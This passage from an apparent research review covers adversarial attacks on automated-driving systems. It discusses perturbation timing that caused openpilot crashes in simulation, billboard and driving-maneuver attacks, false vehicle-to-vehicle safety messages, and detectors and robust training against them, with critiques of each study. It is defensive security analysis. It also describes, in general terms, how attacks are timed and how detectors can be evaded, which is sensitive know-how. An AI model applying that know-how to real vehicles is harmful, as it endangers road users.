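In one scenario, the victim's car travels at 60 mph (26.8 m/s) and starts 75 m behind a car moving at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), so the initial headway time is 2.8 seconds. With a limit of two seconds, the attack would begin when the gap falls to about 54 m. If the cruise control has already slowed the car to 35 mph, the second condition no longer holds, however short the gap.

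The perturbation also has to change from frame to frame, because the lead car grows and shifts in the camera image as the victim's car approaches, and a fixed pattern would soon be the wrong size and in the wrong place. The camera supplies 20 frames a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each update. For each new frame, the attack moves and enlarges the previous pattern, then improves it. It changes only the pixels that most affect the distance estimate, and keeps the changes within the system's expected sensor noise. This limit helps explain why combining the camera with radar did not prevent collisions in the tests. The combined estimate is a weighted average, so a small but persistent camera error still shifts it.

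The victim was openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can install in many car models, connected to CARLA. Zhou and colleagues ran each version of the attack 1,000 times without emergency braking or a driver who could intervene:

| Timing | Perturbation | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| critical moments | optimized and carried over between frames | 100% |
| critical moments | standard gradient attack, five steps per frame | 53.4% |
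| critical moments | random pixel changes | 0.7% |
| random | optimized and carried over between frames | 3.5% |

The difference between 100% and 3.5% may reflect attack length as well as timing. Randomly timed attacks lasted between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, while the context-aware attack's duration depended on the situation. Random timing was also a weak baseline. Start times ranged from 5 to 40 seconds into each run. Without slowing down, the car in the 35 mph scenario would have reached the lead car in under seven seconds, so most random attacks probably began after the cruise control had settled into steady following. An attacker who waited for the car to approach another one might have gained much of the same advantage without any formal analysis.

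Zhou and colleagues then added safeguards. A simulated driver noticed anomalies immediately but took 2.5 seconds to respond, and another check limited the car's acceleration to 2 m/s². They also compared the camera attack with one that used the same timing but altered the acceleration commands directly:

| What the attacker altered | Emergency braking | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| camera images | off, or using the altered images | 82.6% |
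| camera images | using its own unaltered camera | 48.7% |
| acceleration commands | off | 81.9% |
| acceleration commands | on, with unaltered images | 20.3% |

When the emergency brake had its own camera, it came on in every run, but too late in almost half of them. The driver's effect on collisions depended on how easily the driver noticed the pattern on the system's display. With emergency braking off, a driver who reacted to an average change of 1% reduced the collision rate to 20.4%, and one who reacted to 0.5% prevented all collisions. At thresholds above 1.5%, the rate stayed at 82.6%. This sharp difference suggests that the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen for the simulation.

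The last row of the table is the most relevant to false BSMs, because a false radio message doesn't alter the victim's camera images and emergency braking would still work. Even the 20.3% may be too high for a maneuver classifier, because the camera attacker could set the car's acceleration directly, while a wrong label only influences it. That attacker also had full knowledge of the system and could alter its live images, which is far more access than a neighboring vehicle would have. The timing rule applies much better to false BSMs, because their sender can measure the gap and closing speed from outside and save its perturbation for a moment when a delayed reaction would matter.

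### Perturbations that account for the car's movement

Sustaining a wrong output is a separate problem from choosing when to start. In *DeepManeuver*, von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) explain that a single wrong steering output rarely moves a car far, because the car can turn its wheels only so quickly and the network soon produces a new output from the next image. In their simulator, the network received 15 images a second. At 40 km/h with the steering at its limit, the car could turn about 30 degrees per second, or 2 degrees between images.

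An attacker can design a roadside billboard that misleads the network across many images from a normal drive. But if the billboard works, the car leaves its normal path, and its camera captures the billboard from angles that weren't in those images. The pattern becomes less suitable as the car moves further off that path.

DeepManeuver designs the pattern on a billboard while the simulated car moves. It adjusts the pattern, lets the car advance one step, records the new view, then repeats. Each version must produce the desired steering in the newest image while preserving the steering in all the earlier ones, because otherwise the car would not have reached its present position. Von Stein and colleagues then tested the final pattern as a single fixed billboard in new runs.

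Simulations on straight and curved roads compared DeepManeuver with an older method, DeepBillboard, in forcing the car off the road to the left or right. Averaged over 18 combinations of road, direction and pattern resolution, DeepBillboard succeeded in 26% of runs and DeepManeuver in 47%, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. But an improved DeepBillboard, which added random noise while designing the pattern and used a second set of images from normal driving, reached 38%. Accounting for the car's movement therefore explains only 8.6 of the 20.7 points.

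The direction in which an attack steered the car often mattered more than the attack method. On a straight road, all three methods forced the car off to the right in at least 88% of runs. DeepManeuver forced it off to the left in 21–30% of runs, and the other two methods did so in less than 9%. The steering network had trained on a track with five right-hand curves and one left-hand curve, and von Stein and colleagues suggest that this caused the difference. A maneuver classifier trained mostly on highway driving, with few left turns, could have similarly uneven weaknesses.

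In tests, DeepManeuver could also force a more complex movement, a lane change in which the car had to move sideways and then straighten out. The car passed within 1 m of the intended points in just over half the runs, and within 2 m in more than 85%.

The results for DeepBillboard show that a test can mislead when the network does not steer the car. Its developers reported an average steering error of 8.8 degrees, but their car did not act on the network's output, so it stayed on the path for which they had designed the billboard. In von Stein and colleagues' simulator, the method forced the car off a straight road to the left in only 3 of 1,500 runs. Some of this difference may be because von Stein and colleagues had to rebuild the method, as no working code was available.

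However, attacks on a maneuver classifier would not fade for the same reason. A steering network's camera moves with the victim's car, so each wrong turn changes the next image. A classifier that reads a neighbor's BSMs instead receives the neighbor's speed and steering. The victim's movement would affect this input only if the classifier also used the distance between the cars, or if the neighbor reacted to the victim. The attacker would still have to keep the perturbation aligned with a moving window.

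DeepManeuver is also a white-box attack on a simple steering network, with no GPS rule to override its steering output. Such rules protected the agents in CARLA effectively, so DeepManeuver's success rates would probably be lower against a more complete system.

### Black-box attacks on lane-change decisions

A lane-change policy is a network that chooses the next action of the car it controls from numbers describing the surrounding traffic. Zhang, Azad and colleagues attacked two such policies in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (2023). Both were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. One policy chose among five actions: change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The other set the acceleration and steering angle directly.

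Like AutoZOOM, the attack estimates slopes by changing the input in random patterns, but it uses only the sign of each slope and moves every value by the same fixed amount. It repeats this up to 100 times for every decision the car makes, though most successful perturbations took fewer than 50 rounds. The attack aimed to make the first policy keep speeding up, which prevented it from changing lanes, and to make the second apply full throttle while turning right.

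The average reward over 100 episodes fell 65% for the first policy, from 310.58 to 108.22, and 80% for the second, from 232.78 to 45.44. Retraining on altered inputs recovered little of the loss. The reward doesn't measure how often the cars crashed. It gives points at each step for speed and for keeping to the right lane, and subtracts only one point for a collision, so the collision penalty can't explain most of a 200-point loss. For the first policy, the most likely explanation is that episodes ended early in crashes, because forced acceleration should have earned extra points for speed, but confirming this would require a count of collisions.

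The perturbations may also have been much larger than they sound. The attacker could change each sensor value by up to 10%, which Zhang and colleagues equate with 0.2 on the scale of the policy's inputs. They scaled positions that ranged from −100 to 100 m. If the resulting inputs run from −1 to 1, a change of 0.2 moves a neighboring car by 20 m, or about four car lengths. A car could easily detect such an error with its own radar.

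This experiment is the closest of the closed-loop experiments to an attack on a maneuver classifier in its method and numerical inputs. However, its attacker could alter every sensor value at once, including the victim's own speed, while the sender of a false BSM controls only the reports about one vehicle. The simulator, highway-env, is also deliberately lightweight, with simple models of the other drivers and no separate emergency brake in the reported setup. The experiment makes it plausible that small numerical changes could cause a chain of bad lane-change decisions, but it provides no collision rate that would carry over to a real car.

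### Misleading a car by driving near it

An attacker can also cause mistakes without sending false data. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues built Acero, a program that searches CARLA for maneuvers that look ordinary but make an automated car break a safety rule. The attacking car must obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. It also cannot use more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering, which rules out slamming on the brakes in front of the victim.

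At each step, Acero tries several combinations of steering, throttle and braking, rewinding the simulation after each one, and keeps the combination that brings the victim closest to breaking the rule. For collision rules, it measures closeness by taking the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and subtracting the time the victim needs to react or stop.

Song and colleagues tested openpilot and Autoware, an open-source system for more fully automated driving:

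| Victim | Safety rules tested | Test runs | Violations | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | staying in lane, following another car | 2,000 | 219 | 11.0% |
| Autoware | avoiding restricted areas, obstacles, cars that cut in, oncoming cars, and pedestrians or cyclists | 5,000 | 122 | 2.4% |

The two shares cannot be used to rank the systems, because the rules were different. Of the 341 violations, 73.3% ended with the victim hitting another vehicle, a person or an object. In many of the others, the car left its lane without hitting anything. The violations fall into 28 groups of similar maneuvers, so they represent far fewer than 341 separate weaknesses.

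One of the Autoware crashes is especially relevant to maneuver classification. The attacking car began to steer right in front of the victim's car, as if to change lanes, and Autoware predicted that it would continue to the right. As the attacking car passed a stopped police car, the software mistakenly transferred this prediction to the police car. Because Autoware now predicted that the police car would move out of the way, the victim's car did not brake and hit it. Without the attacking car, the victim's car stopped correctly. Autoware had correctly detected both vehicles, but a wrong prediction about one vehicle's maneuver carried through planning and control and caused a collision. However, the error came from matching the prediction to the wrong vehicle, not from misclassifying driving signals.

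Other crashes had less to do with prediction. In 13 of the 28 groups, the attacking car blocked the victim's view. Five groups involved planning errors, and in one, changing a single setting in Autoware prevented the crash. Some violations might have happened without any attack. Autoware's object tracking failed to detect small moving objects such as cyclists and pedestrians, and tests involving them account for 29 of its 122 violations. In those tests, an unguided search did about as well as Acero.

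The maneuvers were also fairly fragile. When Song and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the attacking car's commands, about a quarter of the replays still succeeded. A human driver could therefore need several attempts to cause a violation, although a failed attempt would look like ordinary driving and have few consequences for the attacker.

*A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with and without an attacker in the MetaDrive simulator, to separate the attacker's effect from the victim's ordinary failures. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's internal workings, learns by reinforcement learning, and can only drive in physically possible ways. In preliminary highway tests, it raised the share of runs in which the victim failed its mission by 10 percentage points, though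 a failed mission is not necessarily a crash.

The comparison matters because the victims' performance without an attacker varied greatly. An increase from 5% to 15% would triple a good driver's failure rate, while an increase from 50% to 60% would make a poor driver only slightly worse. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which concerns driving models that combine vision and language, reports that when a simulated car was already driving badly, an attack sometimes hid one kind of failure while causing another. A count of a single incident type could therefore fall under attack.

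If an attacker actually drove in a way meant to mislead a maneuver classifier, the car's reports would be true, so radar and consistency checks would not expose the attack. The same is true when an attacker drives an altered path to mislead a trajectory predictor. However, the attacker would have fewer options, because the car would have to produce every change in the signals by moving safely. Neither study tested whether legal driving can make a BSM-based classifier choose the wrong class.

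### How a disturbance spreads through traffic

A wrong label that causes no collision can still disturb the vehicles behind. Suppose the victim's car slows by 1 m/s for no reason. If each following driver slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the tenth car behind the victim slows by 2.6 m/s. If each slows by 10% less, the tenth slows by 0.35 m/s, and the disturbance dies out.

*Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2023) modeled such effects with 20 vehicles on a circular road. In the main example, half the vehicles had adaptive cruise control, and the attacker compromised half of those. Both the human drivers and the cruise-control systems in the model tend to amplify disturbances, so waves of slower traffic appeared even without an attack.

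The simulations compared three attacks. The first added random amounts to the cars' acceleration, the second added random errors to the measured gap and relative speed, and the third delayed those measurements by one second. The simulations then varied the length of the road and the share of cruise-control cars to find the road's capacity, the largest number of vehicles that can pass per hour.

Only the attack on acceleration clearly reduced capacity. Capacity fell to about 750 vehicles an hour when every car had cruise control and half were compromised. Li and colleagues give the normal figure as 1,250 in one place and 1,100 in another, so the reduction was either 40% or 32%. With cruise control in 60% of cars, they report a fall from 1,900 to 1,100. But 1,900 is also their figure for traffic with no cruise control, and they found that capacity normally declines as cruise control becomes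 more common. The true reduction was therefore probably smaller than the 42% these numbers imply.

The random changes to acceleration were large, with a standard deviation of at least 2.2 m/s², compared with a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s² for the model's cruise-control cars. Physical limits would have cut off the most extreme values, but passengers would probably still have noticed the jolts.

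The false measurements and delays left capacity almost unchanged but caused some cars to follow very closely. Roadside sensors could therefore record normal traffic while the risk of a rear-end collision increased. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (2021) points out that the most common road sensors measure overall flow at fixed points and do not show how individual vehicles behave. Li and colleagues did not calculate a crash rate, so the size of this risk is unknown.

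Random errors in the measured gap partly cancel out, because some make the car brake and others make it speed up, whereas a false "braking" label always pushes the car to slow down. If the car acted on the label, an attacker who triggered it repeatedly could therefore affect traffic more than the random errors did. The circular road may exaggerate how long the effect lasts, because each wave travels around it back to the car that started it.

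### Putting a maneuver classifier in the loop

None of these simulations includes a network that labels a neighboring vehicle's maneuver from its BSMs. Closed-loop research is scarce even for camera-based systems, which are more widely studied. *AD$^2$* (2026) reports very limited closed-loop investigation of the robustness of end-to-end driving systems, which use jointly trained networks to turn sensor data into driving actions. The existing experiments therefore support the individual steps leading to a crash better than the full sequence. They give good evidence that wrong outputs can cause collisions and that independent safeguards can prevent many of them, but they do not estimate how often a misclassified lane change would end in a crash.

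A direct test would need a simulated car that receives basic safety messages (BSMs), classifies the sender's maneuver and uses the label in its planning. The car would also need radar and emergency braking that work independently of the messages. The experimenter could then run the same traffic with true signals, signals altered by the attack, and signals altered randomly by the same amount, and count collisions and near misses in each run.

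Wong and colleagues replaced a network's output with a constant left turn to find out whether any attack on that network could move the car out of its lane. Before designing a perturbation, an experimenter could similarly force the maneuver label to be wrong for a whole lane change. The collision rate would be an approximate upper limit for any attack that works only through the label. If the car rarely crashed even then, a more successful attack on the classifier would add little danger in that situation.

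## Trials of detection and robust design

Sarker and Shen's 2019 detector, which compares a sender's reports with a prediction, runs in the receiving car and uses only radio messages. When an alert such as "emergency braking" or "changing lanes" arrives, the detector checks whether the basic safety messages (BSMs) from the sender and the cars around it fit the alert.

### Predicting the sender's next report

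An LSTM predicts the sender's current speed, acceleration, brake status and steering angle from the sender's last ten reports of these values, which cover about a second. It outputs a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions instead of a single number, so each prediction comes with a normal range. A reported speed of 14 m/s is suspicious if the prediction was 15 ± 0.2 m/s, but unremarkable if it was 15 ± 1 m/s.

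The detector cannot tell from the sender's past driving that the car in front has just slowed down, so it corrects the predicted speed with the Krauss traffic-flow model. The model takes the lowest of three speeds: the road's maximum speed, the speed that suits the gap ahead, and the highest safe speed. When the gap is short, the model gives a car the previous speed of the car in front. Suppose the detector predicts 15 m/s from the sender's past driving, but the car ahead has slowed to 12 m/s. The corrected prediction is about 12 m/s, so the detector accepts an honest report of 12 m/s and flags a report of 15 m/s. Sarker and Shen also added each driver's usual deviation from the model, which reduced the prediction error.

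The detector also calculates where the sender should be from its previous position, speed and steering, and accepts the reported position if it is within normal GPS error of the calculated one. It compares the speeds of three cars in a row, because in dense traffic each should repeat the speed of the car ahead a moment later. If one speed doesn't fit, the detector can identify which car sent false data, as long as no more than one of the three did. For a lane-change alert, it also checks that the target lane has room. It then checks the next few messages, over about 0.3 seconds, for the reactions that a true alert would cause. An alert has to pass every check for its type.

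Two of the published formulas are questionable. The first is meant to test whether acceleration, braking and steering are consistent with one another, but it multiplies their separate probabilities, which is valid only if the signals are independent. A combination of values that are each normal but never occur together could therefore pass. The second uses a t-test to compare the latest second of data with the data before it, but interprets a large t-statistic as similarity instead of difference. This may be only a misprint, since a detector that followed the formula as written would probably have done badly on lane-change alerts.

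Sarker and Shen collected driving data from 29 volunteers, who each drove a Honda Civic through a city for 50 to 60 minutes. The average error in predicted speed reached 12% for some of the data. At 15 m/s, a 12% error is 1.8 m/s, nearly three times the 0.65 m/s shift in the earlier example of a 4.35% perturbation. A speed threshold loose enough to avoid constant false alarms for a driver with errors that large would miss that shift, though the position check might catch it after several seconds.

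The trial ran in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with 50 cars on a two-lane road 2.5 km long. Fifteen of the cars sent false alerts. Sarker and Shen measured precision, the share of flagged cars that really were attackers, and recall, the share of attackers that the detector flagged. Their detector did better overall on both measures than two older methods that check only location, but Sarker and Shen show the values only in charts.

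The conditions favored the new detector. Every attacker drove between two honest cars, whose reports could expose it. The attackers also faked the sending time in one of every five false alerts to deceive an older method that relies on it, but they made no comparable attempt to deceive the new detector. Sarker and Shen call their design immune to colluding attackers because the receiving cars don't consult one another. But the design relies on BSMs from the sender's neighbors, so two attackers driving one behind the other could confirm each other's false speeds and make an honest third car's reports look false.

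### When false messages are rare

The rule-based detector in Sarker's dissertation achieved 91.75% precision and 87.72% recall in a traffic simulator supplied with real driving data.

Precision depends on how common false messages are in the test. If the test contained 1,000 false messages and 1,000 true ones, the detector, with 87.72% recall, would catch 877 of the false messages. At 91.75% precision, it would raise 956 alarms in total, 79 of them for true messages. The false-alarm rate would be about 8%.

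Suppose that only one message in a thousand is false. Out of a million messages, the detector would catch 877 of the 1,000 false ones but also flag about 78,800 true ones, so only 1.1% of its alarms would be correct.

| Assumed share of false messages in the test | Implied false-alarm rate | Alarms that are right if one message in 1,000 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| 30%, the share of attackers in the 2019 simulation | 3.4% | 2.5% |

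At this level of attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from the 7.9% in the table to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct.

A receiver could wait for several alarms about the same car before reacting. This helps a great deal if false alarms occur at random, but much less if most come from drivers with unusual habits, who would set off the detector repeatedly. Waiting also gives a real attack more time to work. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the receiver responds. Ignoring one BSM loses a tenth of a second of data, but ignoring a true emergency-brake alert could lead to a collision.

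### Comparing predicted lane changes with real ones

In *Security Defense of Transportation Networks against Cyberattacks*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions between a car's reported signals and its actual maneuver. Their detector uses the signals to predict how likely the car is to change lanes, then compares this prediction with what the car does.

The prediction combines an LSTM with a model from game theory, which studies decisions that depend on what others decide. One player is the car that may change lanes. The other is the car behind it in the target lane, which can either speed up or make room. The first car gains if the new lane is faster, and the payoffs of both depend on how hard they would have to brake to avoid a collision. The model calculates the payoff that each car can expect when neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. It then converts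 the difference into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*U*₁ − *U*₂)))

Here *U*₁ is the expected payoff of the car that may change lanes, and *U*₂ is that of the car behind. The probability of a lane change is 0.88 if *U*₁ exceeds *U*₂ by 2, and 0.12 if *U*₂ exceeds *U*₁ by 2. The first car's payoff also includes its sideways acceleration, because drivers often drift slightly before changing lanes.

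Training penalizes the LSTM when its predictions differ from real drivers' decisions, weighted at 70%, or from the game model, weighted at 30%. The data came from I-24 MOTION, a system of roadside cameras that records vehicle positions 25 times a second on a highway in Nashville. Kim and colleagues used 1,028 lane changes from one day as labeled training examples. They used half of the 948 lane changes from the next day to compare the LSTM with the game model during training, and the other half for testing.

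Combining the LSTM with the game model added little accuracy. The combined model was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the LSTM alone and 91.3% for the game model alone. Its probabilities were better, with a mean squared error of 0.069, compared with 0.076 for the LSTM and 0.097 for the game model. Three older lane-change models reached only about 57% accuracy, but they are a weak baseline, because always predicting "stay in lane" would have been right in 72% of the test cases.

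To detect an attack, the system adds up the differences between the predicted probability of a lane change and the real maneuver (1 for a lane change, 0 for staying) over ten camera frames, or 0.4 seconds. If the predicted probability is 0.95 in every frame but the car stays in its lane, the score is 9.5. With a threshold of 9.0, this triggers an alarm, while a steady probability of 0.85 does not. The real maneuver has to come from a source that the attacker cannot alter, such as a roadside camera, and Kim and colleagues assume that one is available.

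The researchers simulated two attacks on the recorded drives. In the false-data attack, the reported speeds suddenly rose by 10–15%. In the denial-of-service attack, new data stopped arriving and the reported speed stayed at its last value.

| Attack | Threshold | Attacked drives detected | Normal drives flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 9.0 | 50 of 50 | 22 of 474 | 0.39 s |
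| Denial of service | 8.9 | 50 of 50 | 24 of 474 | more than 1 s |

The frozen data took longer to detect because nothing contradicted the prediction until the car began to change lanes. After Kim and colleagues tuned the threshold and the number of frames, accuracy rose to 99.1% for false data and 97.9% for denial of service, and the method still detected every attack. They appear to have chosen these settings from results on the same test drives, which would make the figures optimistic. LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method, was slightly more accurate without the game model on false data, at 99.5%, but less accurate on denial of service, at 93.6%.

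The size of the false-data attack stayed at 10–15%, so the experiment doesn't establish how small a change the detector can catch. The simulated attack was also crude. For a car moving at 25 m/s, a 10% jump adds 2.5 m/s between two frames, which implies an acceleration of more than 60 m/s². A simple check for physically implausible acceleration would catch that without a neural network. An attacker who raised the speed gradually would be harder to detect.

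False alarms would again be a problem in practice. At the settings in the table, the detector flagged 4.6% of normal lane changes in the false-data test. If an attacker falsified one lane change in a thousand, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every falsified lane change.

Lin's *Deep-Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Changing Scenarios* also uses neural networks, including an LSTM, to detect attacks on a vehicle that intends to change lanes. It proposes two stealthy attacks, which would be a harder test for detectors than sudden jumps in speed.

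### A lane-change policy trained under attack

A car could also learn to make safe decisions from false data, without having to detect it. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that selects whether the car stays in its lane or moves left or right. For a lane change, a second module sets when the car starts to move and how it accelerates, taking into account how the car behind in the new lane will probably react. The reward favors higher speed and penalizes near-collisions, harsh acceleration and disturbance to the cars behind.

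During training, a simulated attacker with access to the policy's weights alters the measured gaps to nearby cars to make a collision more likely. The changes can have an L2 norm of at most 3.5 m, or about one car length. The policy then learns from the results of its decisions under attack.

The test used a circular three-lane road in SUMO on which a fifth of the cars were slow, so that the others had a reason to overtake. These are the averages over 40 runs:

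| Version | Speed (m/s) | Traffic flow (vehicles per hour) | Potential collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without the timing module | 7.42 | 2,226 | 0.00 |
| With the timing module, no penalty for disturbing traffic | 7.46 | 2,242 | 0.65 |
| Full version | 7.60 | 2,287 | 0.10 |

The full version was 2.4% faster than the simplest one, which avoided potential collisions mainly by staying in its lane. In another test, the full version averaged fewer than five potential collisions at every attack strength.

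These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of training under attack, because they don't include the same policy trained on accurate data. The attack may also have been much weaker than its 3.5 m limit allows. The settings specify five search steps, each moving the perturbation by 0.001 times the slope. Starting from zero, the search would reach the limit only if the slope averaged about 700. The published procedure also allows a random starting point, but the attack would then be little more than random noise unless the slopes were very steep.

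The trial is therefore only weak evidence that training can protect a lane-change policy. Zhang, Azad and colleagues had less success in 2023. Retraining on altered inputs recovered little of the lost reward, though their attacker could change every sensor value, not just the gaps. Kim and colleagues did not test black-box attacks but recommend doing so in future work.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

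A detector that contains a neural network has the same kind of weakness as the classifier it protects. Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues tested this in *VehiGAN* with a detector of false BSMs. Their motivating threat is an attacker who sends false data and adds a perturbation to hide it.

The detector comes from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One network produces imitation driving data, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from real data. After training, the discriminator can score incoming messages by how unlike real driving they are. Shahriar and colleagues trained 60 such pairs and kept the discriminators that did best on a set of sample attacks. For each check, VehiGAN selects some of these discriminators at random and averages their scores.

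The system first splits speed and acceleration into components along two axes and calculates how position, speed and heading changed from one message to the next. Each discriminator then reads ten successive messages, so it receives related quantities together. For example, the change in position should equal the speed multiplied by the time between messages.

The test data came from simulated traffic on a map of Boston, with 35 kinds of false report. Shahriar and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a false sample receives a more suspicious score than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. VehiGAN with ten discriminators averaged 0.89 and had the best score for 20 of the 35 kinds, though often in a tie. An autoencoder, which flags data that it cannot rebuild accurately, averaged 0.93 when given the same calculated quantities as VehiGAN, but only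 0.66 when given the original message values. The physical relationships between signals therefore mattered more than the type of network.

Every detector failed when a car added the same offset to its position in every message. The car's movements remained consistent with each other, and the scores were between 0.48 and 0.53. Shahriar and colleagues suggest comparing positions with a map, which could reveal a car that appears to be driving beside the road, but a small offset could still place the car in the wrong lane.

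#### Making honest messages look false

The adaptive attacks used FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient. One version altered honest messages to trigger false alarms. The detectors normally flagged 1% of honest data. When the attack changed the input values by 1%, individual discriminators flagged about half of the honest data on average, and when it changed them by 2%, they flagged nearly all of it. Random 1% changes had no effect.

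Combining discriminators helped considerably. Even when the attacker knew all of them and attacked them together, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in most configurations with more than five candidates and at least five in use. A perturbation that misled one discriminator usually didn't mislead the others.

This attack is of limited use to someone who wants to send misleading signals unnoticed. Digital signatures prevent an attacker from altering another car's messages, so the attacker could only make their own messages look suspicious. That might discredit the detector, but it would also draw attention to the attacker.

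#### Making false messages look honest

The other version of the attack tried to hide false messages, which is closer to what someone attacking a maneuver classifier would need. It failed even against single discriminators. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the detector is inherently robust to such attacks, but their test was fairly easy to pass.

The failure of the FGSM attack is weak evidence that VehiGAN would detect a perturbation aimed at a maneuver classifier. FGSM takes only one step, while stronger attacks take many. The attack also started from obviously false data, such as random positions or a heading opposite to the real one, and could change each value by no more than 2%, which is far too little to make random positions look normal. A perturbation aimed at a maneuver classifier changes genuine signals slightly, so there is much less that is abnormal to detect.

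### Adversarial training of intrusion detectors

In adversarial training, a network learns from perturbed examples with the correct labels to become less sensitive to such changes. Viti tried this on detectors of malicious CAN messages in *Adapt or Get Schooled*, using recordings from five car models. One method attacks the network as it trains. The other attacks a separate, ordinarily trained "teacher" network, and the new network learns from the resulting examples.

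Viti tested three network designs with several gradient-based attacks. The table gives averages over the cars and attacks. The F1 score combines precision and recall on unaltered data, and higher is better. "Direct attack" is the share of detected malicious messages that an attacker with the network's weights could alter to escape detection. Among messages that had already fooled another network, "transferred attack" is the share that also got past this one.

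| Network | Training | F1 score | Direct attack success | Transferred attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ordinary | 0.51 | 11.5% | 86.9% |
| Fully connected | attacks on itself | 0.66 | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Fully connected | attacks on a teacher | 0.60 | 23.0% | 51.2% |
| Convolutional | ordinary | 0.81 | 10.6% | 41.2% |
| Convolutional | attacks on itself | 0.83 | 4.6% | 26.4% |
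| Convolutional | attacks on a teacher | 0.84 | 5.4% | 24.4% |
| LSTM | ordinary | 0.77 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| LSTM | attacks on itself | 0.86 | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| LSTM | attacks on a teacher | 0.86 | 4.5% | 20.8% |

For the convolutional networks and LSTMs, both methods cut the success of direct attacks by roughly half without reducing the average F1 score. This is encouraging, because adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary data.

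The fully connected networks, which have neither filters nor memory, became easier to attack directly. Viti attributes this mainly to how the test selected messages. The direct test includes only malicious messages that a network already detects, so a network that detects more of them is also tested on harder cases. On data from a Chevrolet Impala, the ordinary network detected no malicious messages and was left out of the average. The network trained on attacks against itself detected about a third, and nearly all of those could then escape detection. However, the teacher-trained network also detected none on the Impala, so the Impala results cannot explain why the success rate of direct attacks on it doubled.

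The transferred attacks have a similar problem. The test selects messages that the other network detected before they were perturbed, but the network under attack might have missed some of them even without a perturbation. Part of the improvement in the last column may therefore come from better detection of unperturbed messages.

Detection was still poor in some cases even when the malicious messages were unaltered. On data from a Subaru Forester, the network with the best recall missed about two thirds of them. Viti did not run black-box tests.

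A developer could train a maneuver classifier the same way, by adding perturbed driving windows labeled with the true maneuver. The perturbations would have to resemble what a real attacker could send. If they contained impossible jumps in speed, the classifier might learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to smooth changes that fit the traffic.

### When the attack fits the checks

An attack that uses traffic context tries to stay within the limits that a context-based detector enforces. Sarker worked on both the attack and the detector and reports a success rate of 71.49% for the attack and recall of 87.72% for the detector, but neither figure measures how often the detector catches the attack. About 9% of attempts would mislead the classifier unnoticed if the detector caught successful perturbations as often as other false information, rising to about 71% if the perturbations always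 stayed within the detector's limits. The group's suspicion-free attack might come closer to 71%.

Three of the five defenses faced an attack that adapted to them, but neither of the detectors that compare a car's signals with the surrounding traffic did:

| Defense | What the attacker did | Did the attack adapt to the defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarker and Shen's alert detector | sent false alerts and positions | no |
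| Kim and colleagues' lane-change detector | raised speeds by 10–15% or froze them | no |
| Kim and colleagues' lane-change policy | altered measured gaps by up to 3.5 m | yes, using the policy's weights |
| VehiGAN | changed values by up to 2% in one step | yes, including attacks on all its discriminators together |
| Viti's intrusion detectors | altered malicious messages in many small steps | yes, in the direct attacks |

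Even in the adaptive trials, the attackers had to deceive only one system. An attacker facing both a maneuver classifier and a detector has to find signals that mislead the classifier and also pass the detector's checks. Stricter checks leave fewer such signals, but the checks must still accept everything that honest drivers do. If the classifier misclassifies signals that a real car could plausibly produce, a detector that examines only the signals cannot block those signals without also rejecting honest reports. Making the classifier more robust would address those mistakes directly.

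#### Checking the label as well as the signals

The lane-change detector of Kim and colleagues suggests another approach. An attacker might alter the signals of a car that is changing lanes so that the victim's classifier outputs "lane keeping". Transfer attacks rely on different networks making the same mistakes. If the detector's network also predicts no lane change, the roadside camera contradicts it and the detector raises an alarm. To avoid this, the attacker would need signals that mislead the victim's network but not the detector's.

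The check only works after the car has started to move over, and then takes another 0.4 seconds. A classifier is most useful before that, when it can warn the following car. The check would therefore limit how long a wrong label lasts but wouldn't prevent it.

#### What independent sensors add

Radar can provide a similar check without a roadside camera. Suppose the leading car brakes at 3 m/s² but continues to report a steady 15 m/s and positions consistent with that speed. If the following car's radar measures relative speed to within 0.5 m/s, the contradiction appears in less than 0.2 seconds. A check based on messages from other cars, with a tolerance of 1.8 m/s, would take 0.6 seconds even if another car ahead were braking in the same way. If the road ahead of the sender were empty, no other car's report would contradict the false speed.

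This radar could not detect a shift of 0.1 m/s, but the shrinking gap would still be inconsistent with a wrong "lane keeping" label, however small the changes to the signals.

Neither Sarker and Shen's detector nor VehiGAN uses radar or cameras in the receiving car. Adding these sensors would not cover every vehicle, because they generally need a clear view, while BSMs can arrive from about 1,000 meters away and from cars hidden behind a truck. BSMs add the most information about these hidden cars, but the receiver is least able to check those messages.

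## Evidence from physical vehicles and deployed systems

The danger from false safety messages depends on how many cars receive them and what those cars do in response. By the end of 2025, a few million cars could exchange safety messages, mostly in Europe and China. These cars were still a small part of traffic and used the messages mainly to warn drivers.

### How many cars exchange safety messages

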